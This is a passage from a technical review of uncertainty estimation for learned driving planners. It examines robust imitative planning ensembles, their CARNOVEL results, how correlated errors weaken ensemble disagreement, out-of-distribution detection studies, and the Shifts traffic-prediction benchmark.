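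Each planner attempted each task ten times, with a different random initial state of the simulator. An attempt succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. Filos and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent:

| Planner | Abnormal turns | BusyTown | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deep imitative model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
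| Best case | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Averaged logs | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Worst case | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |
| Teacher with privileged information | 2.9 | 65.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Both cautious rules beat the single model in all four groups. Neither is clearly better than the other, since the worst-case rule does better on abnormal turns and roundabouts, while averaging does better on hills and in BusyTown.

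The best-case planner is the most informative comparison in the paper because it differs from the other ensemble planners only in how it combines the scores. At roundabouts it succeeded in 6% of attempts, compared with 42% for the worst-case rule and 20% for the single model. The extra models helped there only when the planner took account of their low scores. On hills, however, the best-case rule did slightly better than the single model.

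Even in the best result, the car fails at most of the roundabouts. Filos and colleagues say they introduce their adaptive variant because safety requires better performance.

### How firm the results are

On abnormal turns, the success rate is 87.1 ± 14.2 for the worst-case rule and 74.3 ± 11.3 for the single model. If these margins are standard errors, as the paper says, the difference could easily be due to chance.

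The margins are probably standard deviations across ten rounds of attempts. If a planner completes two of the five roundabouts in nine rounds and three in the tenth, its average is 42% and the standard deviation across rounds is 6.32, which exactly matches the paper's 42.00 ± 6.32. Similarly, the single model's 20.00 ± 9.42 fits eight rounds with one success, one with none and one with two. The margins for hills and abnormal turns fit the same pattern. If the margins are standard deviations, the standard errors would be about a third as large, and the advantage of the worst-case rule would be about twice its standard error on abnormal turns and six times at roundabouts.

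This makes chance variation between attempts a poor explanation for the roundabout result, but the test included only five roundabouts. In a typical round, RIP completed two of them and the single model completed one. Repeating the same five roundabouts ten times gives good evidence about performance on those five, but much weaker evidence about performance on others.

The infraction counts are less favourable than the success rates. On abnormal turns, the averaging rule succeeded more often than the single model but had more infractions per kilometre (7.9 against 5.6). This can happen because an attempt fails at its first infraction, and any later ones in the same attempt raise only the count. The worst-case rule had fewer infractions than the single model in every group, with 4.3 against 6.2 at roundabouts, but the spread is large. A camera-based baseline had 3.7 at roundabouts but completed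 only 8% of its attempts.

Distance travelled does not show a clear difference between the planners either. In their blog post, Filos and colleagues cite the distance driven without infractions as evidence that RIP is safer. In the full results in the paper's appendix, the distances on abnormal turns are 102 metres for both cautious rules and 108 for the single model. At roundabouts, the averages are 217 metres for the worst-case rule, 271 for the rule that averages logs and 240 for the single model.

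One baseline matches the paper's methods in BusyTown, although according to the abstract they outperform all the baselines on CARNOVEL. This baseline is the teacher in learning by cheating, a method that first trains a network with access to the simulator's exact state and then trains a second network to copy it from camera images. The teacher succeeded in 65.5% of BusyTown attempts, slightly more than either cautious rule, and had 2.6 infractions per kilometre, against 3.2 for the worst-case rule. The results table in the main text leaves out BusyTown, and the comparison of the planners' success rates in BusyTown appears only in the appendix.

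A real car could not use the teacher, because the teacher needs the simulator's exact state, which no sensor provides. The teacher also failed almost completely on the unfamiliar road shapes. Still, its BusyTown result suggests that RIP's ensemble helps mainly on unfamiliar road layouts. In heavy traffic, exact information about the surroundings may help at least as much as the ensemble does.

### When the right plan is not on the list

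The planner can choose a good plan only if the search reaches one. Gradient search is slow because every step evaluates all the models. With four models and 20 steps, one plan takes 80 model evaluations, each followed by a gradient calculation. In the blog post, Filos and colleagues concede that querying several models may take too long when time is critical.

Filos and colleagues also tested a faster method that chooses from a fixed library of plans. They grouped the autopilot's four-second paths from Town01 into 64 clusters and kept the centre of each. The planner scores these 64 paths and takes the best, which is 20 times faster than the gradient search. This method drove as well as the gradient search in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, and they used the gradient search for CARNOVEL.

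The likely reason is that a library of paths from right-angled town streets may not contain the curve of a particular roundabout, and no rule for combining the models can choose a path that is missing. Limiting the planner to 64 ordinary paths prevents it from choosing a bizarre one that the models happen to overrate, but also rules out unusual paths the car may need.

The workshop paper had been more optimistic. Tigas and colleagues used a library of 128 paths, which they reported made planning 400 times faster. The cautious rules still outperformed the single model at roundabouts. They measured how often a plan left the road in recorded scenes, where the car did not have to follow the plan. That may explain why the weakness became clear only in the later driving tests.

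### Warnings before a crash

Filos and colleagues also tested whether the variance u(y) gives early warning of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds beforehand, an interval taken from studies of drivers' reaction times. RIP's variance was a useful warning, unlike the single model's negative log-density, which is high when the model's own plan is unlikely under that model.

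This supports the argument that a single density cannot show whether a scene is familiar. The comparison is not quite direct, though, because the two signals were tested on different scenes, with each method supplying its own 50 crashes.

The test also shows the limits of choosing a cautious plan. RIP crashed in all of the test's 50 scenes, often after its models had begun to disagree. The planner always returns the plan with the best combined score, however bad that score is, and high variance does not make the car stop. Filos and colleagues show examples in which the planner detects the shift but still fails to recover.

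The variance is also computed for each plan, so it can stay low in an unfamiliar scene. In the table of three plans, the models disagree strongly about y1 and y2, but the variance of the chosen plan, y3, is only 0.2, which would not trigger an alarm. That is fine if y3 is safe, but dangerous if the models agree about it by mistake.

### Swapped labels in the published code

The blog post includes a short program for the method, in which the labels for the worst and best case appear to be swapped. The program minimises a loss, which is the negative of a plan's score, so the smallest of the models' losses corresponds to the highest score. The line labelled "worst case model" takes the smallest loss, which is the best-case rule, and the line labelled "best case model" takes the largest, which is the worst-case rule. The averaging line is correct.

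The program is probably an illustration rather than the code used in the experiments. With its optimiser, 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 would move each coordinate of the random starting plan by only about 0.02. Filos and colleagues released their full code as a library called OATomobile. Its introductory example builds a RIP planner from four models with the setting "WCM", for worst-case model, but does not show how that setting combines the scores, so it leaves open whether the same swap occurred in the experiments.

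This is worth settling because a swap in the experiments would reverse the worst-case and best-case rows of every table, and the 42% at roundabouts would belong to the best-case rule. The averaging results would not change, and they are better than the single model's in all four groups, so they are the safest evidence that combining several models helps.

### The cost of pessimism

A pessimistic planner may keep the car from moving. Demonstrations contain many moments when the expert waits at a red light or behind another car, so standing still may score well under every model. Suppose the car at the roundabout has a fourth plan, to stay where it is, with a score of −3 under all three models. This plan beats y3 by 2 points under the worst-case rule (−3 against −5), but by only 1.3 under the averaging rule.

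Only the goal term can then make the car go. If the goal term favours y3 by 1.7 points, the car drives round the island under the averaging rule but waits under the worst-case rule. If nothing in the scene changes, the planner will choose the same plan again, and the car may wait indefinitely.

Tests by Samsami and colleagues give some support to this concern. They ran RIP and the single model on 100 tasks in each of two CARLA towns, with three trials per task. In Town01, where the models had been trained, RIP stood still for long periods slightly more often than the single model. In Town02, it did so in 43% of tasks, compared with 30% for the single model. It hit another car slightly less often there (40% of tasks, compared with 44%), but its total failure rate was higher (83%, compared with 74%).

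Pessimism cannot be the whole explanation, because in Town01 RIP also had more collisions than the single model, which excessive waiting would not cause. Samsami and colleagues do not state which combining rule they used, and attribute such failures to models learning the wrong cues. If every model in an ensemble has learned to stay still because the car is already still, no rule for combining their scores will help. The results show that the advantage Filos and colleagues found on unusual roads does not extend to every driving test.

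Pessimism also lets a single bad model override the others. Suppose a fourth model is useless and gives every plan in the table a score of −30. The worst case is then −30 for y1, y2 and y3, so the three useful models have no influence and the plans differ only in their goal term. Although the rule is meant to make the car careful, the car would take whichever route best suits the goal, possibly straight across the island.

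A sound model can also have this effect. As an earlier section explained, a model whose spread σ is ten times wider at every step has a maximum log-density about 184 points lower. Such a model may be the best calibrated in the ensemble, since a wide spread is appropriate in an unfamiliar scene. But it will usually give the lowest score, and its scores vary little between plans. The narrower models affect the choice only when they score a plan lower than the wide model does.

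The averaging rule does not have this problem, because a model that scores every plan 184 points lower reduces every average by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is a practical reason to average the logs, whether or not Bayesian decision theory justifies it.

Filos and colleagues suggest softer rules for such cases. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which averages the worst part of the scores. With four models, a CVaR rule might average the two lowest scores. Once the useless model has joined the ensemble, the plans then score:

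- y1: (−30 − 20)/2 = −25
- y2: (−30 − 18)/2 = −24
- y3: (−30 − 5)/2 = −17.5

The planner again chooses y3. Averaging only the lowest score would give the worst-case rule, and averaging all four would give the averaging rule, so the designers can set the degree of pessimism anywhere between the two. Another option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score:

average of log q(y|x; θ_k) − λ × u(y)

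A larger λ makes the planner avoid disagreement more strongly. This rule can fail because a plan that every model scores badly has low variance and so receives little penalty. The workshop paper used a "soft pessimistic" rule, which replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation. In the table of three plans, it gives −20.0, −18.0 and −5.6, almost the same as the worst case. The soft rule makes the search smoother but offers little protection against a bad model.

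Both approaches remain in use. *World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, describes PETS, a planner that trains an ensemble to predict the next state and samples possible futures across the ensemble's members. It also covers pessimistic planners, including an adversarial kind designed for worst-case robustness without explicit uncertainty estimates.

The choice of rule depends on how much to trust a single model that disagrees with the others. When three models give a plan high scores and a fourth gives it a very low one, the fourth may be faulty, or it may be the only one that has extrapolated correctly to the new scene. The scores alone do not show which is true, and a softer rule reduces the fourth model's influence equally in both cases.

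## When the models agree and are wrong

The calculations that made the worst-case rule look safe in the previous section assumed that the models' errors were independent. But models of the same design trained on the same demonstrations are likely to share many of their mistakes.

### How much of the error disagreement reveals

Suppose that K models predict how far along the road an expert would be in four seconds. Over many unfamiliar situations, each model's error averages zero and has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If r is not negative, we can split the error of model k into two parts:

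e_k = c + d_k

Here c is the same for every model and has variance rs². The individual parts d_k are independent of c and of one another, and each has variance (1 − r)s². Two results follow:

1. The difference between two models' predictions is d_j − d_k, because c cancels. The expected variance among the predictions is therefore (1 − r)s², if we divide by K − 1, as is usual for a small sample.
2. Averaging the predictions shrinks the individual parts but leaves c unchanged, so the average's error has variance rs² + (1 − r)s²/K.

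If s = 10 metres, r = 0.9 and K = 5, the variance among the predictions is 10 square metres and the variance of the average's error is 92. The models therefore differ by about 3 metres, while their average is wrong by about 9.6. Adding models hardly helps, since even an infinite number would leave an error of about 9.5 metres. If r were 0, disagreement would overstate the error, because the five models would differ by about 10 metres while their average was wrong by about 4.5.

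If the correlation r were constant, disagreement would still rise and fall with the error, and engineers could correct for the difference in size. But if r rises in unfamiliar scenes, it can hide an increase in error. Suppose s is 1 metre and r is 0.5 in town, while s is 10 metres and r is 0.995 at roundabouts. The models then differ by 0.7 metres in both places, although their errors are ten times as large at the roundabouts.

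Correlation also weakens the worst-case rule. In the earlier roundabout example, four models scored the safe plan correctly and made independent errors on the other plans. The rule chose a dangerous plan 0.003% of the time, compared with 90% for a single model. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the rule would choose a dangerous plan about 57% of the time, so the ensemble would still help, but far less.

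Where demonstrations exist, a shared error can be measured, but the usual formulas count it as noise. A network that predicts a mean and a variance fits the variance to its own squared errors. If every member of an ensemble predicts 8 where the expert always chooses 5, the best-fitting σ is 3, and the ensemble predicts 8 ± 3 with no disagreement among its members. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks in their deep ensemble were flexible enough to represent the curve, but regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, kept them from learning the oscillations. In that region the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low.

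Jiménez and colleagues also point out that the models in an ordinary ensemble differ only because of randomness in training. The ensemble doesn't capture how the models would have differed if the experimenters had collected other data. Robust imitative planning adds some of this variation by training each model on a random resample of the data, but every resample still comes from Town01.

### Ensembles whose members hardly differ

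Most of the evidence on whether real ensembles disagree enough comes from image classification. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes. They tested several scores for detecting unfamiliar images on nine foreign datasets, which included unseen object classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives averages over the nine datasets. Its last column shows how many foreign images are accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. "Energy" is a score computed from a network's outputs before the softmax.

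| Score | AUROC | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62% |
| Disagreement among five networks | 0.835 | 79% |
| Average entropy of five networks | 0.881 | 57% |
| Energy of one network | 0.886 | 48% |
| Average energy of five networks | 0.902 | 43% |

Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a worse detector than the entropy of a single network. On the plant and animal photographs, it accepted 90% of the foreign images, compared with 59% for single-network entropy. However, averaging the members' entropy or energy worked better than using either measure from a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that the members make different detection mistakes, which partly cancel in the average.

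Disagreement did badly because it can be high only if the members are individually confident. Five networks that all spread their probability evenly over the classes agree perfectly, although each is uncertain. The exception in the tests was ImageNet-O, where disagreement performed best. Its images were selected because a trained network classifies them with high confidence.

The same masking can occur in a planner with Gaussian outputs. As an earlier section showed, a wide spread σ almost removes the penalty for deviating from the predicted centre. Models that sensibly widen their spread in an unfamiliar scene will therefore seem to agree about a plan, even if their predicted centres are metres apart.

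ImageNet-O is a more encouraging comparison for planners, because its images, like the plans a search finds, were selected for scoring highly under a model. If the search used only one model, the others might well give its plan a lower score. But a planner that searches with all its models at once tends to find plans that they all overrate.

Disagreement can also fade as models grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. On photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), which the networks had never seen, disagreement shrank as the groups grew from one network to twelve. This follows from the derivation above, because averaging M models divides the variance of their individual parts by M, so the disagreement between groups falls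 to (1 − r)s²/M. With s = 10 metres and r = 0.9, groups of twelve differ by only 0.9 metres but are still wrong by 9.5 metres.

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network already averages over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less about both familiar and foreign images, with little change in accuracy. Disagreement still separated foreign images from familiar ones, and detection improved slightly with width, although it worsened modestly in the CIFAR-10 test. Lower disagreement matters most for a system with a fixed alarm threshold, because disagreement among larger models may never reach a threshold that engineers chose for smaller ones.

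Theory also gives a reason to doubt that disagreement among large models measures uncertainty due to limited data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analysed random-feature regression, which resembles a network that trains only its last layer. For models with more features than training examples and little or no regularisation, they proved that the variance among models equals the expected squared gap between one of them and an infinitely wide model. Disagreement in this setting measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger, which may differ from how much it would change with more data. Real networks also train their earlier layers, so the theorem is only a guide to their behaviour.

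The evidence closest to driving comes from road traffic. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested ensembles of five graph neural networks. Such a network makes predictions for the points of a graph by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. One of their eight datasets asks for traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network:

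| Method | Typical speed error | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution everywhere | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline but had a much worse negative log-likelihood, which also penalises overconfidence. The ensemble was confident almost everywhere, whereas the Gaussian process became less certain further from the measured points.

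On the other datasets, the ensembles generally beat the constant baseline but did only slightly better than a single network. They raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% in well-known image tests. When the researchers shifted the inputs, the gain stayed below 3%. The ensemble members computed nearly the same function despite having different weights.

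Vieira and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing. All the members fit the labels at the training points, so they agree there. If their predictions also change slowly between those points, they cannot diverge much before the next one. The researchers derive a mathematical limit on disagreement from this argument. The limit applies to graph networks, so it does not cover the deep imitative model. But every architecture makes some ways of extrapolating from the data more likely than others, and members with the same architecture share that bias, which raises r wherever the bias is wrong.

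### When the Bayesian average does worse

An ensemble only roughly approximates the posterior, but a closer approximation doesn't necessarily make predictions more reliable in novel situations. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that is very slow but represents the posterior much more accurately than the usual shortcuts. The resulting networks generalised surprisingly poorly under distribution shift. The Bayesian average was over 5% more accurate than a single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

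*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of 0, so multiplying them by any weight gives 0. The training data therefore contain no information about these weights. Their posterior is the same as their prior, and each network sampled from it has random weights there. If noise brightens the corners at test time, each network multiplies the new values by its random weights and passes the results to later layers.

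Standard training avoids this because it penalises large weights. A weight that doesn't improve the fit shrinks towards zero, so the corners stop affecting the network's output. The same difference appears whenever a new input breaks a linear relation that held throughout training, such as two sensor readings always adding up to 10. On digits altered by fog or changes in brightness, one kind of Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Each member of the ensemble comes from standard training, so the unused inputs don't affect its output.

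This shared habit can be dangerous in a planner. Suppose a pattern in the laser grid that never occurred in Town01 marks the central island at a roundabout. Ensemble members whose weights for that pattern are zero may all ignore the island and agree on a plan across it. Networks sampled from the posterior would respond to the pattern at random, so their plans would be poor but would at least differ. Ignoring the pattern would be right if it were noise, but the demonstrations don't show whether a new signal is noise or an obstacle. The tests by Izmailov and colleagues described here measured accuracy, not whether disagreement among the sampled networks would have given a useful warning.

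Their remedy is a prior that allows little variation in directions in which the training inputs do not vary. It made the Bayesian networks considerably more accurate under most shifts, although they were still less accurate than a single network on images with altered contrast. The prior in effect makes the sampled networks ignore the same signals as the ensemble, so they may share its blind spot as well as its accuracy.

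Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, takes nearly the opposite approach, starting from one trained network and varying its weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. The sampled networks still fit the training data but can differ elsewhere. The method uses a linear approximation of the network, which may also protect its accuracy because, as Izmailov and colleagues note, the average prediction of a model that is linear in its weights is the same as the single network's. Miani reports that the method detects unfamiliar inputs better than established methods do, but thinks that Bayesian deep learning in general still lags behind standard training, and that larger models and datasets reduce overconfidence but do not eliminate it.

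### New inputs that look familiar

Methods based on distance from the training data can also miss a novel input, because the network may give it almost the same internal features as a training input. Researchers call this feature collapse.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show this with two clusters of points in a plane. Their network learned to separate the clusters by squeezing the whole plane onto a line. A point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. When a Gaussian process sits on top of the network, its training objective encourages this, because it contains the penalty log|K + s²I|. As before, K holds the kernel values between training inputs and s² is the noise variance. The penalty falls as the features become more alike, so training rewards the network for discarding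 differences.

The remedy limits how far the network may shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

Here h(x) is the features of input x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound keeps the features from changing abruptly.

In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data, one method had an AUROC of 0.498 without these limits, no better than chance, and 0.959 with them. The failure was barely visible in accuracy on familiar images, which was 93.6% without the limits and 95.7% with them. The two versions used different network designs, so the limits may not account for the whole gain. But *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar effect. Without a constraint on the features, some foreign images looked as typical as familiar ones, and with it the two groups no longer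 overlapped.

Preserving every difference between inputs makes it harder for a network to ignore the irrelevant ones. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes the ability to ignore irrelevant features as a strength of neural networks. It also warns that constraints designed to detect novelty may not give good estimates of epistemic uncertainty, especially near the training data. A driving network should ignore the colour of parked cars but not a traffic island. If neither feature helps it imitate an expert in Town01, training gives it no reason to treat them differently. An ensemble does not solve this problem if all its members ignore the same relevant feature.

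Another approach is to train a density model p(x), which scores the scene itself rather than plans for it, as an imitative model q(y|x) does. A system could then refuse to drive where the scene's score is low. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can score unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10 and expressed its scores in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 bits and images of house numbers only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house number received a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

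A bell curve in 100 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the centre, but its samples lie about 10 standard deviations away, where the density is lower by a factor of about e⁵⁰. A foreign dataset clustered around the centre would therefore score higher than the curve's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, which puts them nearer the centre. Making photographs greyer also raised their density. A laser scan of a wide, empty junction is similarly plain, so a density model might rate it more likely than a scan of an ordinary street.

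Similar arithmetic applies to plan scores. In a deep imitative model whose spreads stay the same from plan to plan, a path that follows the predicted centre at every step scores about 40 points above a typical expert path, because the expert path loses an average of half a point for deviating from the centre in each of its 80 coordinates. A search can therefore find plans that outscore nearly all the demonstrations, so a very high score does not by itself show that a plan is typical of experts.

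### Is the scene new, or is the plan wrong?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better uncertainty estimates will not fix these failures. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an image, while detection has to determine whether the image comes from a different distribution. In one of the paper's tests, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs, so it gave dogs features much like those of cats, and a detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks preserve more distinctions, but the improvement with size is slow. On a difficult set of new object classes, a linear detector using the largest network still scored below 0.95, even though it was trained on examples of images from those classes, which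 no real system would have.

They go further and argue that a method could measure epistemic uncertainty perfectly and still fail to detect any strange inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, so it shrinks as data rule out the alternatives. With unlimited training data it would reach zero, but strange inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection became worse, until it was close to that of a single network.

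Whether uncertainty about remote inputs vanishes depends on which models are under consideration. A last layer has a fixed number of weights, and enough varied data will determine them all. In Young's example with two regions, however, unlimited data from one region do not reduce uncertainty about the other. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observed both outcomes when comparing two approximations to a Gaussian process on data with a gap in the middle. The approximation with a fixed number of features was very uncertain in the gap with a thousand training points, but with a million it was as confident there as near the data. The more flexible approximation remained uncertain in the gap. The objection is therefore strongest against models with a limited set of adjustable parameters, although it is correct in general that uncertainty about models differs from novelty of inputs.

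A defender of robust imitative planning can accept the distinction and reply that a planner needs to check whether its plan can be trusted, not whether the scene is new. A street full of carnival floats is new, but if every plausible model stops the car behind them, the car can safely stop. The disagreement measure u(y) suits this check because it evaluates one plan at a time. Li and colleagues say that for many applications, coping with unfamiliar inputs matters more than flagging them, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered but recognisable images fell by over 10%.

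The reply holds as long as at least one of the models is right about the new scene. Suppose an expert follows other cars at a speed of 1 metre per second for every metre of gap, but never exceeds 13 metres per second. The demonstrations contain only gaps of 2 to 10 metres, so the expert never reaches the limit in them. One planner's models are all straight lines of speed against gap, while another's are lines that level off at an unknown maximum speed of 10 metres per second or more.

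| Gap | Expert's speed | Straight lines that fit | Lines with a maximum that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 11 m/s | 11 m/s | 10 to 11 m/s |
| 50 m | 13 m/s | 50 m/s | 10 to 50 m/s |

The reply holds for the planner whose models include a maximum. Its models nearly agree at 11 metres, where the plan is sound, and differ widely at 50 metres, where it may not be. The other planner has only one straight line that fits the data, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero at both gaps. At 50 metres it would drive at 180 kilometres per hour without any warning. Every model available to it is wrong, and more demonstrations with short gaps would not reveal this, because they would fit the same line.

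A novelty check would catch this error, because a gap of 50 metres is far outside the demonstrated range. It might also flag the gap of 11 metres, where the plan is fine. Both kinds of check are therefore useful to a planner. Checking whether the models disagree avoids needless alarms when at least one model is good, and a novelty check can reveal a risk when none of them is. But the novelty check depends on the quality of the features or densities it uses, and it would miss a roundabout if the network represents it as an ordinary bend.

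These studies do not show how often real planners are in the position of the straight-line planner. The main tests by Xia and Bouganis, Kirsch, Izmailov, van Amersfoort, Nalisnick and Li all used images, and most involved classification. The correlated-error formula applies to any group of models, and unused weights or discarded features can occur in a driving network as easily as in a classifier. The detection scores are much harder to apply to planners, because in most of these benchmarks a foreign image belongs to none of the known classes, so any label is wrong, whereas a planner's output for a new scene may still be good.

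There is some direct evidence that planning models do not share all their errors. In the crash test by Filos and colleagues, disagreement about the plan gave a useful warning four seconds ahead. Researchers could measure how correlated the models' errors are by having an expert drive the unfamiliar roundabouts and measuring each model's errors against the expert's path. None of the studies above has done this for a planner.

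## Tests on recorded traffic and on robot arms

Recordings of real traffic show what each driver did next, so researchers can measure a model's errors even in cities that were not in its training data. With simulated robot arms, they can repeat a task dozens of times and count the failures. Researchers can use both to test uncertainty scores outside a single driving simulator.

Accounts of such tests often merge three abilities, though an uncertainty score can be good at one and useless at another. Detecting a shift means telling scenes from a new city or kitchen apart from scenes like those in training. Predicting failure means identifying the outputs that will turn out badly, whether or not the scene is new. Choosing a better plan means using the score to switch to a different plan that works better.

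### Predicting traffic in unfamiliar cities

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) released 600,000 driving scenes, each ten seconds long, from the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and a detailed map, and has to predict where a vehicle will go in the next five.

The scenes cover six places, three seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather, but the standard split uses only the place and whether there was rain, sleet or snow. All the training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The final test mixes more dry Moscow scenes with scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, including some with precipitation. A dry Moscow scene does not count as shifted, whatever the season or time of day.

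Malinin and colleagues adapted robust imitative planning (RIP) to predict the paths of other vehicles and used it as a baseline. They built one version from deep imitative models and another from simpler recurrent networks, with up to five models in each ensemble. The main results use only the averaging rule, so they are not evidence about the worst-case rule.

Both versions did worse in the new conditions. The average distance between predicted and actual positions rose from 1.03 to 1.30 metres for five recurrent networks, and from 1.42 to 1.75 metres for five deep imitative models. These averages weight each of a model's candidate paths by the model's confidence in it. When only the best candidate was counted, the deep imitative models were slightly more accurate than the recurrent networks, probably because they produced more varied candidates.

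### What a retention curve rewards

Malinin and colleagues tested how useful the uncertainty scores would be to a system that can ask a human for help. They replaced predictions with the correct answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plotted the remaining average error against the share of predictions kept, which gives an error-retention curve. The area under the curve is small if the uncertain predictions are also the inaccurate ones.

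Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8 metres. The table shows the average error that remains under two rankings:

| Predictions kept | Largest errors ranked most uncertain | Smallest errors ranked most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.81 | 2.19 |

A random ranking would on average give a straight line from 3 to 0, with an area of 1.5. In general, a random ranking gives an area equal to half the model's average error. On the full test set, the five recurrent networks had an average error of 1.08 metres, so a random ranking would give an area of 0.54, but their actual area was 0.26. The deep imitative models had an area of 0.41, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. Both uncertainty scores were therefore much better than chance at flagging bad predictions.

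The area also shrinks when the predictions themselves improve, so a smaller area does not prove that the uncertainty score is better. Going from one recurrent network to five reduced the area by 12%, but it also reduced the average error by 7%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in area. Adding models did not always help. When the researchers measured error by a version of the negative log-likelihood, going from one deep imitative model to five increased the area from 14.3 to 15.2.

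### Why the same scores could not detect the new cities

These scores flagged bad predictions but barely distinguished the shifted scenes from the familiar ones. On the final test, their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty was high in all the scenes and hid the difference.

The two results are compatible. Much of the traffic in Ann Arbor probably consists of cars driving straight ahead, which a model trained in Moscow can predict well, while a crowded junction in Moscow may be much harder. Malinin and colleagues designed the benchmark with this in mind. They argue that a model should be confident under a distribution shift if it still predicts well, and uncertain about rare scenes it predicts badly, even if they come from the city where it was trained.

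Another part of *Shifts* shows that the best score for detecting shifted data can differ from the best score for identifying inaccurate predictions. Ten models predicted air temperature, and the test included climates and months missing from the training data. A measure of disagreement between the models detected the shifted data with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for total variance, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. But total variance was slightly better at separating accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, scoring 52.4% against 50.4%. This makes sense because forecasts can be wrong due to noise as well as gaps in what the models have learned.

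### A detector that uses gradients

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, improved considerably on the *Shifts* baselines at detecting shift. Their method adds a detector to an existing prediction network without changing the network:

1. Split the five seconds of observed movement into an earlier and a later half.
2. Stretch the earlier half to the usual input length and pass it through the existing network's encoder, which turns it into internal features.
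3. Train a new decoder to predict the later half from these features. No labels are necessary, because the recording already contains the answer.
4. In use, calculate the decoder's loss on the later half, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer. The length of this gradient is the score.

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the internal features would change the loss, and it can rank scenes very differently from the loss. For a Gaussian prediction with spread σ, the loss is error²/(2σ²) + log σ, apart from a constant, and its slope with respect to the predicted centre has size error/σ². An error of 0.2 metres with σ = 0.1 gives a loss of −0.3 and a slope of 20. An error of 4 metres with σ = 2 gives a loss of 2.7 and a slope of 1. The small but confident mistake therefore has the larger slope despite its lower loss. The actual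 score also depends on the last layer's weights, but this may partly explain why the loss and the gradient performed so differently.

On *Shifts*, the gradient reached an AUROC of 0.71, while the loss was near chance at 0.51. The best earlier method, which fits a density model to the network's internal features, reached 0.57. The choice of layer matters a lot, since the gradient with respect to all the decoder's parameters reached only 0.59.

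De Vita and colleagues compare their gradient score with the RIP baselines only on shift detection, where those baselines were close to chance. They do not report retention curves, so their result shows that the score is better at detecting new cities and weather, but not whether it is better at detecting bad predictions.

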